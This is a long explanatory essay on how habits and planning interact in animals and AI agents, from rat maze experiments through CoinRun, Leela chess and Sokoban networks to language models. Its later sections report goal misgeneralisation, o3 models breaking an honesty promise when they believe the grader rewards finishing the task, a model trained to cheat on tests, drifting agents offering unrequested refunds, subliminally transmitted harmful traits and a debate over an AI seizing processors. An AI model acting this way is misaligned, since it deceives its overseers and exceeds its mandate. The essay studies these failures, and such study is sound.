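Suppose the rat is in a maze where a left turn leads through a corridor to the food box, and a right turn leads through another corridor to the water box. With γ = 0.9, the entries linking each turn to its box are both 0.9. If the food is worth 10 and the water 4, the left turn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right turn 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Once the rat learns that the food is worthless, the left turn's value falls to 0 and the rat goes right, without repeating the journey.

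Now suppose the food keeps its value, but an experimenter reroutes the corridors so that the left one leads to the water and the right one to the food. The stored visits still link the left turn to the food. Even if the rat starts inside the corridors and learns where they now lead, its values at the first turn stay at 9 and 3.6, so it goes left and gets water. It has to make the whole journey again, or replay it in a world model, to correct the stored visits.

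In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people. Participants first learned two routes, each with a beginning, a middle and an end. They then practised only from the middle onwards, after the researchers had swapped either the rewards at the two ends or the connections leading to them. Finally, they chose between the two beginnings. The best choice had reversed in both cases, but people changed their choice more reliably when the rewards had been swapped than when the connections had. A pure planner would do equally well in both cases, while a pure successor representation would fail completely when the connections changed. Neither matched the results, so people probably combined stored predictions with some planning or replay.

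The stored visits also depend on the agent's old policy. If the rat has always walked past a third box on its way to the water, the entry for that box is zero. Putting a large reward there adds nothing to the value of turning right, because the agent multiplies the reward by zero.

In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) tested artificial agents in three grid mazes by moving the only reward after 10,000 attempts. Agents with a successor representation changed their policies in far fewer attempts than agents with ordinary stored values, which kept returning to the old location. But the successor-representation agents still had to find the reward, and in the hardest maze, those with an ordinary successor representation didn't find the best route within 10,000 attempts on average. A version that could also choose how many times to repeat an action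 relearned about 3.5 times as fast as the next fastest agent, probably because it explored further.

### When is it safe to store a plan?

Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, give conditions under which an agent can reuse its planning. *Active inference* is a theory that treats action as a form of statistical inference. The agent represents its goal as a probability distribution over the outcomes it prefers, and scores each plan by its *expected free energy*:

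G(plan) = KL[ predicted outcomes ‖ preferred outcomes ] + expected ambiguity

Each plan's score has two terms, and a lower score is better. The first term is large when the plan is likely to lead to unwanted outcomes, and the second is large when the agent's observations would leave it unsure what state it was in. The agent turns these scores into a probability for each plan and can store the probabilities for later.

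The stored probabilities work only under four conditions:

1. The agent knows what each plan will lead to.
2. Its preferences stay fixed.
3. It visits each state once and only once.
4. One of the plans it considers is good enough to become a habit.

The third condition matters because the agent stores only one answer per state, but a courier who passes the church twice on her round may need to turn left the first time and right the second. Revaluation breaks the second condition because the preferred outcomes are part of G. Changing them can change the score of every plan, but the stored probabilities stay the same.

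Maisto and colleagues tested stored plans in a simulated maze with four possible reward locations. The reward stayed in one place for 20 trials and then moved. At the start of each trial, the simplest version of their agent checked whether any stored plan had a probability above 0.9 for the location where it believed the reward was. If so, it carried out that plan without further planning.

This agent began to act on habit around the fifth trial. After the reward moved, it kept going to the old place for about four trials. The reward was missing 5% of the time even in the right place, so a single failure wasn't convincing evidence of a change. The agent then became unsure where the reward was, returned to planning, and formed a new habit by about trial 30.

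Two other versions checked the current situation before using a stored plan. They took slightly longer per trial but should respond better when the agent receives a warning. Maisto and colleagues compare the simplest version to someone who hears that the coffee machine is broken and walks to it anyway.

Maisto and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the overtrained rats, which they present as speculation. An animal that has spent a long time in an unchanging cage may come to believe that nothing there ever changes, and so ignore evidence that something has. It would then be slower to return to planning, even if its habit were no stronger than before.

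In the simulations, the reward moved but the agent's preferences never changed. If the agent had stopped wanting the reward, the reward would still have been where the agent expected it, so nothing would have prompted the agent to plan again.

### Are animals' habits stored plans at all?

In Maisto and colleagues' model, habits are the stored results of planning. A 2015 study of human planning by Quentin Huys and colleagues gives this idea some support. People solving problems that took several moves came to reuse particular sequences of actions instead of working out each move again. In Daw and colleagues' model, by contrast, the habitual system learns values from reward alongside the planner and copies nothing from it.

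In *Habits without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig reject both accounts. They propose that repetition alone strengthens a habit, whether or not the action is rewarded. In a simple version, each action has a strength H, which moves a fraction α of the way towards 1 when the animal takes the action and towards 0 when it doesn't. With α = 0.1, H rises from 0 to 0.88 after 20 repetitions in a row.

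O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum…*, report one argument for this view, which is that a system that runs on stored values is an odd explanation for behaviour that is insensitive to value. The phone-app experiment in *A novel free-operant framework* adds some evidence. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on learning from reward were more likely to follow the new goal after devaluation, the opposite of what the stored-value account suggests.

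The basic rat experiment can't show whether the rat is acting on a stored value, a stored plan or a habit built by repetition. No food arrives during the test, so we would expect the rat to keep pressing in all three cases.

The repetition account also resembles copying when the agent has a planner. If the planner chooses the actions at first, repetition strengthens whatever the planner chose most often, much as training on its recorded choices would. But once the habit takes control, repetition strengthens the habit's own choices, even if the planner would no longer make them. A policy trained only on the planner's output doesn't reinforce itself in this way.

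### When an agent's own routine misleads it

An artificial agent's habit can also fail when neither the goal nor the rules of the world have changed. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent's regular behaviour creates a misleading cue.

The main example is a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which of two goals to reach. It doesn't see the signal again, but it can remember earlier observations. Reaching the right goal earns 1 point, reaching the wrong one loses 1, and each step loses 0.1.

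A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows that row to the matching goal. Once it always does this, it no longer needs to remember the signal. If it is in the upper row, the signal must have been green. The cue works only because the agent put itself there. Suau and colleagues express the difference with the *do-operator*, which describes placing the agent somewhere regardless of how it would normally arrive:

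R(at the green goal) = +1, but R(do(at the green goal)) = +1 or −1

To test whether agents relied on this cue, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one row to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can cross back, but one that looks only at its location heads for the wrong goal.

They trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning methods. *PPO* learns only from the current policy's experience, while *DQN* also learns from a store of older experience. The PPO agents at first improved in both mazes, with and without ice. As they settled into a routine, they got worse on the ice but still did well without it. DQN agents did well in both mazes when they stored their last 100,000 experiences, but got worse on the ice when they stored only 10,000. By then the smaller store contained little except their recent routine.

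The same thing happened in two other small environments. In one, the agent had to fetch a key at the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end. It learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it had the key, so it failed when it started there without the key. In the other, the agent's observations always showed which row it was in, but it learned to ignore that information because it never visited the lower row. A diversion then forced it into that row.

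In the T-shaped maze, PPO agents no longer got worse on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of their own, but random actions weren't enough in the corridor with the key. Suau and colleagues used these simple environments to explain the problem and left open how common it is in realistic ones. They also cite earlier findings of agents that used a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to choose what to do next.

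All these agents learned from reward, but copying a planner can create the same cue. In recordings of a planner that always takes the two usual routes, location predicts the correct action at every step after the first, so a policy can fit those steps perfectly while ignoring the signal. DAgger, which asks the planner for advice in states the policy visits, helps only if one of its policies leaves the usual routes. A more direct remedy is to run the planner from random locations with random signals. Where the two signals require different moves from the same place, a policy that ignores the signal will then be wrong about half the time, so training penalizes ignoring it.

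### Can the goal be an input to the habit?

One response to all these problems is to give the habit the current goal as an input. PlayPolicy's robot policy already works this way, and O'Reilly and colleagues argue that a system without a world model could in principle take both goals and internal drives, such as hunger, as inputs. If the courier's habit receives "market" or "hospital" along with the junction, it can learn a different turn for each destination.

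But a policy won't necessarily use this input. The coloured signal in the T-shaped maze also indicated the agent's goal, and the agent learned to act without using it. For a policy to learn to use the input, training has to include situations in which different goals require different actions.

Suppose a policy choosing between food and water receives the current value of the food as an input, while water is always worth 4. If the food is worth between 5 and 10 throughout training, the planner always chooses food. A policy that ignores the input can then make no mistakes in training, but may still choose food when its value drops to 0. If training instead uses values spread evenly from 0 to 10, the planner chooses water 40% of the time. Ignoring the input would make the policy wrong on at least 40% of the examples, so it has to learn when to switch.

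Giving the goal as an input therefore works best for goals that designers can list or vary in advance, such as destinations, target positions or prices within a known range. A town with 200 junctions and 200 possible destinations has 40,000 combinations of the two. At 2 seconds each, the courier's planner could work through them all in about 22 hours. If customers can also ask her to avoid any one of 300 roads, there are 12 million combinations, which would take about 278 days. A neural network doesn't need to be trained on every combination, because it can often generalize from similar ones. But it can't be relied on to handle a new kind of request, such as keeping a parcel level, if nothing in its training resembled it.

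The input also has to be up to date. If the planner learns that the market's order is cancelled but the habit still receives "market", the habit will continue to the market. Even with the correct destination, the habit can't respond to a bridge closure unless it observes the bridge and was trained on examples in which the closure changed the planner's route.

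## Can a habit come to pursue a goal of its own?

Suppose the market cancels its order, but the courier still turns left at the church out of habit. If she has learned only the turn, a roadblock on the next street will leave her stuck. But she may find a way round it, and may also get to the market from streets she has never driven before. Her habit then competently serves a goal that her planner no longer has. This can do more harm than a habit that only repeats old turns, because her skill gets her past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped her.

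### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in a new situation. It can fail to do anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it can keep its skills but use them for something other than the intended goal, which is *goal misgeneralisation*.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. Let R be the intended reward, E the training environments, E′ the new ones, and π^R a policy that maximises R. A policy π has misgeneralised its goal if there is another reward R′ such that

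in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R is different

This definition is easy to satisfy, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward. A courier stuck in a dead end does perfectly if the reward is for staying in that dead end. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a sequence of states and actions, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) η(d)

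p_agent is the probability of the behaviour τ if the system is pursuing some reward R, and p_device is its probability if the system is following an arbitrary rule d. The weights η are the probabilities of each reward or rule before anyone observes the behaviour. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device.

Suppose the courier passes ten junctions, with three turns at each, and takes the shortest route to the market. An arbitrary rule would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of producing that route. If she were taking the shortest route to one of 200 equally likely destinations, the chance would be 1 in 200. The second explanation makes her trip about 295 times as probable, so we can reasonably say she was heading for the market.

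Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid. One policy always went to the square where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For a policy that got lost when it started from a new square, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually change the environment and observe what the agent does.

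### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, then put it in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and tried to cure the problem:

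| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of two possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person has chosen the goal | 71.70% |

The coin often lies on the way to the right, so even an agent that ignores it collects it in more than half of the levels. The standard agent's rate was only 3.63 percentage points higher, perhaps because it avoided more monsters. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

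ACE is a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. It recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 new levels, without any rewards, and compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each, and the agent then trained on the chosen function. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although Armstrong and colleagues present the method as a solution.

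More varied training is a simpler remedy. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. But designers have to know which feature to vary, and a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

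The wrong goal tends to be easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or is achieved more often. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

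Even the parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a value function, and the value function gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. Neither part had learned to seek the coin, and the policy didn't seek the wall, which the value function rated most highly.

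### Why copying a planner does not settle the goal

The CoinRun agents learned from reward, but a planner's example can leave the goal just as uncertain. If every recorded trip ends at the market, the turns fit "go to the market", but they also fit "go to the end of the riverside road" and "go where the other vans are parked". All of these goals belong to the set

G(D) = { R : a⋆_R(s) = a⋆(s) for every state s in D }

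where a⋆_R(s) is the best action for goal R and D is the set of training states. A policy that copies the planner perfectly on D has the same loss whichever of these goals its behaviour would serve elsewhere. The goals come apart only when, say, the market moves to another square. Policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates a misleading cue, is one way for such a set to become larger than the designers expect.

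Training a policy to copy a search's visit counts instead of its chosen move somewhat narrows the set of goals the policy could have learned. Two goals can have the same best move but rank the other moves differently, and the visit counts reflect part of that ranking. But they can't distinguish between goals that match completely in the training states.

A few examples can separate two goals if the policy is confident. Suppose the goals call for different actions in 2% of the training states, and a policy that follows the wrong goal gives the planner's action a probability of 0.001 in those states. Its loss is 6.9 on each of those examples, which adds 0.14 to the average loss. Training can reduce this loss by teaching the policy the right goal, although a large network might memorise the exceptions instead.

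### A planner inside the policy

A network could also pursue a goal by searching for actions that achieve it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the training process the *base optimiser*, and a trained network that does its own optimising a *mesa-optimiser*. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle only through its designers' work and does no search itself.

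The work covers when training will produce such a network and what objective the network will have. Training adjusts a network based on its outputs, so an unintended internal objective can persist as long as it leads to the right outputs on the training data. In new situations, the network might search effectively for ways to achieve that unintended objective.

One reason to expect training to produce search is that search can compress a complicated policy. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that a short program that looks ahead could reproduce the moves in a long book of chess openings. But search takes more computation than looking up an answer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Information passes only upwards through these layers while the network computes one token, so the network has to learn a repeated step of the search, such as evaluating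 a position, separately wherever it occurs.

Abram Demski objects that the definition leaves out some powerful optimisers. In *Selection vs Control*, he distinguishes *selection*, which tries many options and keeps the best, from *control*, which follows a single path and corrects it along the way. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it has only one flight, which it steers towards its target as conditions change. A chess program is a controller during the game and uses selection to choose each move.

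The CoinRun agent may be only a controller, since it could reach the end of a level by moving right and reacting to obstacles. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that a goal can misgeneralise without it. Demski thinks a controller without search could also be badly misaligned, but wouldn't do harm through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which an agent behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

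### Are amortised agents safer?

Millidge argues that amortised agents are safe because they stay close to what they have learned. Given enough computing time, a planner can find an action unlike anything it has done before. A policy trained on examples has to generalise from them, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can do this accurately very far from their training data. He also expects further training to make the policy match its examples more closely, so if few of them are unsafe, a better-trained policy should be safer. If one example in 10,000 contained an unsafe action, a policy that matched this frequency exactly would take about 100 unsafe actions in a million decisions.

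On this view, designers of amortised agents have to choose the training data as carefully as the reward, and the main danger is misgeneralisation. CoinRun shows that this danger can be serious even when individual actions stay close to the training examples. The agent ran and jumped much as it had in training, but because the situation had changed, those actions led it to the wrong place.

Millidge also questioned whether an amortised agent would remain one. For some problems, solving them directly may be the best way to get the right answer, so training could create a planner inside the network. He thought this would be difficult in the networks of 2022, which had a fixed number of steps and no recurrence (feeding results back through the same layers), but said that this assessment might change. Experiments on chess and Sokoban have since tested whether networks learn to plan internally.

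### Looking ahead without a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero policy network without its tree search. The network learned from an earlier Leela model's search records, so its policy is a habit copied from a planner. It has 15 layers and represents each of the board's 64 squares separately.

They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. To test whether the network looked ahead, they checked for signs that its choice of first move depended on information about the player's next move, two turns later (after the opponent's reply).

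Their first method was *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, ran the network on the altered position, and copied its internal activity for one square into a run on the original position. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the later move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle that was unrelated to either move or to the change lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

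They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's destination back to that of the first move. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a small probe to read the later move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used the same method on an untrained network.

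This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does consider alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

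Looking ahead doesn't always determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles that the same network solved in an intermediate layer and then got wrong, although signs of looking ahead were still present. In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

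They then ran the same puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training data. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the preference for quiet moves didn't come from the planner's choices in those positions. The positions had probably never occurred in training, and the network seems to have applied a rule to them that usually works elsewhere. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A habit can therefore acquire a preference that conflicts with its planner's choices, although a preference for quiet moves is much less than a separate goal.

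### Plans in Sokoban

The Sokoban networks provide stronger evidence of planning, but they learned from reward and had no planner to copy. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that processes each position three times before moving. They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

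The network built these routes step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues saw it drop routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made it wait for five steps before its first move, the plans predicted its later actions better.

To check that the plans controlled behaviour, they built 200 levels of each of two types, with a short and a long solution. They then altered the network's activity to represent the long route. The table shows how often it took that route, for changes in the first, second and third layers:

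| Change to the plan | Using the trained probes | Using random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks the long way round | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| The agent pushes a box the long way round | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found similar plans on harder levels. A probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the plan for a box altered the agent's next action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when success meant that at least one of the alternative directions worked, because the network often didn't follow changes that would have trapped a box. The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to improve its plan.

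A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described much of the mechanism. The network stores planned movements in parts of its memory called *path channels*, with separate channels for each direction. Its connections extend a path by one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative signal, which travels back along the path and erases its last few steps so another route can take over. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

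These results weaken one part of Millidge's case by showing that training can produce planning inside a policy, even in a network that isn't recurrent, such as Leela's. But they don't show that any network has an objective of its own. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal score that their Sokoban network might use to compare plans and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser requires both such a search and an explicit objective. The Sokoban network's goal seems to lie partly in connections that start paths at the target squares.

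### Would a capable agent apply one goal everywhere?

A network may plan in some situations and act on simple habits in others. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, discusses whether this can last as AI systems become more capable. Both participants accept that an AI able to carry out a six-month research project must pursue goals and overcome obstacles. They disagree about whether it would use any available means, such as trying to take over someone else's processors if it ran short of computing power.

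One participant, Matt, thinks a habit might not come to pursue a goal of its own. A system can know how to break into a server without using that knowledge in its plans, just as it might choose chess moves by search but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. In his view, AI systems become more capable largely by storing more useful evaluations and habits of thought, which together can produce goal-directed behaviour in one area without extending to others. He also suggests that training a system to do research in the style of a particular scientist might limit which strategies the system considers, without the style becoming part of a goal that it weighs against others.

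The other participant replies that research constantly requires an agent to notice what it lacks and find a way to get it. Training on thousands of varied problems would make this a general procedure, and lacking processors is much like lacking anything else. A plan to take over processors would also be more like the training data than at least ten of the steps in any really new project. Local rules would tend to fail, because an agent stuck for months might notice that it had never considered certain ideas and deliberately look for them.

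Matt answers that general procedures depend on how a system stores its knowledge. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given only her name. An agent built on such a model might look for useful knowledge in every situation but find it only in some. By the end, the other participant accepted that a simple local rule could replace planning if the rule affected only a single word, but still expected the general procedure to override more complicated rules.

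The dialogue relies on thought experiments, but some theory now addresses the same question. Suppose a model trains on a million episodes, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a rule that works in only one of them gets 100,000 episodes of practice. With 10,000 environments, it gets 100. A strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the scoring program rewards, can benefit from all million episodes either way. More variety therefore favours the general strategy, even if it was rare at the start.

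*Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a simple mathematical model. The rarer this kind of reasoning is before training, the more varied the environments must be for it to take over. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

This is in tension with the CoinRun results, in which more varied levels helped the agent learn the right goal. Varying the coin's position separated the coin from the end of the level. But if the scoring program scores every new environment as the designers would, adding environments doesn't separate what the designers want from what the program rewards.

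### Models that aim to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether language models learn such a strategy. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, by learning behaviour that happens to score well.

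As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They did not put the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

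They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of the model | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
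|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be honest, but its honesty depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during training across 14 coding tests, though not equally in every test. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. The grader's preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

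The measurement doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. These models also learned from reward instead of copying a planner. But the result matters for distillation, because a fast policy trained to copy the conclusions of a reward-seeking model's slow reasoning would also copy answers that model chose because the grader would score them highly.

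Højmark and colleagues warn that training in more varied environments may not remove this tendency. An agent that runs past the coin loses reward when the coin's position varies, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in every new environment. If developers penalise a misbehaviour, the model may learn only that the grader marks it down in that setting.

### Drift through memories and training data

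An agent's behaviour can also drift without any change to its network. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues studied language-model agents that improve themselves by storing and reusing their experience. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings began to offer refunds that customers hadn't asked for. A coding agent refused almost every harmful request at first, but only a little over half of them after it had built up a memory of past work.

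A habit can come to pursue its own goal when an agent retrieves past actions along with a measure of their success, and that measure leaves out part of the real goal. For example, a customer may give a high rating because they were pleased to get a refund, even if it wasn't justified. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

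Training data can carry a trait even when nothing in it seems related to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on number sequences from a model with harmful tendencies also passed on some of those tendencies, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

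The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Let Δ be the small change in a network's weights that gave the teacher its trait. When a student with the original weights learns to match the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by approximately

δ = α JᵀJΔ

where J describes how the outputs on the training examples respond to each weight, and α is a small positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

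Δ · δ = α‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. The argument fails if the two networks start with different weights, because the same adjustment can then have a different effect in the student. In the experiments, traits generally didn't pass between models from different families, and they didn't pass when the student read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them.

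An agent that trains its quick answers on its own slow reasoning usually meets this condition, because the teacher and the student are the same model. Yu and colleagues used majority vote to filter the training answers for correctness, but such filtering wouldn't necessarily remove a trait that the answers carry in this way.

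## What happens when habits steer the planner that trains them?

A planner can correct its habit only on the options it examines, and in many systems the habit determines which ones it examines. In expert iteration, the training loop behind the Hex and Go programs, the search spends most of its time on moves the network suggests, and the next network learns from the search's choices. If the courier never considers the riverside road when she plans, planning can't make taking it a habit.

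### How a low probability hides a good move

At each position, AlphaZero's search follows the move with the highest score:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the move's average result so far, and P(a) is its *prior*, the probability the network gives it. N is the number of simulations from this position, n(a) is the number of those that tried this move, and c sets how much the prior matters.

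Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1.25. The network gives a prior of 0.999 to a familiar move worth 0.5 and 0.001 to a move that wins the game. The search hasn't tried the winning move, so its Q starts at 0 and its score after N simulations is 0.00125√N. This reaches 0.5 when √N is 400, so the search first tries the winning move after about 160,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move. With a prior of 0.01, the first try would come after about 1,800 simulations, and with 0.1, after about 30.

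*What model does MuZero learn?* gives MuZero's version of the rule in full. In this version, c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N, so the first try comes sooner, at about 44,000 simulations, which is still far more than most programs run.

If the search stops at 1,600 simulations, the winning move gets no visits. A network trained on visit counts will then lower the move's prior, and each halving of the prior roughly quadruples the number of simulations needed before the search tries the move. The mathematical argument that search improves on the network doesn't rule this out, because it relies on correct value estimates. For this move, the search has only the default value of 0.

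One try can be enough to make the search switch to the new move if the value function scores the resulting position as a win, since Q then jumps to 1. But the value function is trained on games that the program plays, and the program has rarely played this move. If the value function scores the position too low, the search soon drops the move.

### What random noise can fix

AlphaGo Zero's designers dealt with this problem by adding noise to the priors at the *root*, the position from which the search starts:

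P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

Here p(a) is the network's probability, and the η(a) are random numbers that add up to 1. They are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose settings usually put most of the weight on a few moves. If the winning move gets an η of 0.2, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.05, and the search tries it after about 100 simulations.

Such luck is rare on an open Go board with 362 options, where a particular move gets an η of at least 0.2 in about one search in 1,000. A program that plays millions of games will search common positions 1,000 times or more, but it may meet an unusual position only once.

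Noise at the root also does little for moves deeper in the tree. A sacrifice may win only with a follow-up that the network also gives a low prior. The noise can make the search try the sacrifice, but the follow-up keeps its low prior, so the sacrifice looks like a blunder. The program would have to play the sacrifice anyway before a new search could start from the next position and apply noise there.

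Stronger noise also makes the search spend more simulations on bad moves, and the extra visits end up in the training targets. KataGo, an open-source Go program, removes many of these visits before training. Gumbel MuZero addresses the same problem by randomly sampling candidate moves, without a separate noise term.

### When the planner knows only the habit's world

A planner with a learned world model depends on the habit in another way, because the agent's usual behaviour determines what experience the model learns from. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes a model that predicts only what matters for planning, such as future values and policies. Its training does not require it to be accurate about actions the agent never takes.

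MuZero's predictions get worse for behaviour unlike that in its training data, even if that behaviour is better. *What model does MuZero learn?* found that, in two simple control tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. A deeper search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy earns more reward.

Searching more widely may not correct a prior that hides good options, because MuZero's planning can fail completely without the prior. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the prior kept the search on action sequences that the model predicted more accurately, so the prior can also protect the planner from bad predictions. When the researchers gave the planner the true rules of the environment, extra simulations made up for the missing prior much faster. An agent with a learned model probably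 needs real experience of unfamiliar actions before a wider search will help it.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, built this dependence into their agent on purpose. A simulated robot moves through a T-shaped maze using a camera. It forms an *intention*, a list of four numbers that a policy network turns into movement. The habitual intention depends only on what the robot has seen. The planner searches for an intention whose predicted result matches a goal, with a KL penalty for departing from habit. The robot then acts on an average of the two, weighted by how certain each one is:

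z = (z_h / σ_h² + z_g / σ_g²) / (1 / σ_h² + 1 / σ_g²)

The subscripts stand for habit and goal, and σ is the standard deviation of each intention. To simplify, let −1 mean "left" and +1 mean "right". If the habit is −1 with a σ of 0.2 and the planner's intention is +1 with a σ of 0.4, the average is −0.6 and the robot goes left. The planner also stops early once the combined intention is certain enough, so a habit with a small σ can cut planning to a single round.

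Han and colleagues trained robots to use the left exit, then removed its reward and switched the goal to the right exit. In the first two trials after the switch, robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training often changed direction, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps did so less often. Longer training also made relearning slower. Part of the delay arose because the planner also needed time to adapt, possibly because of the penalty that ties it to habit.

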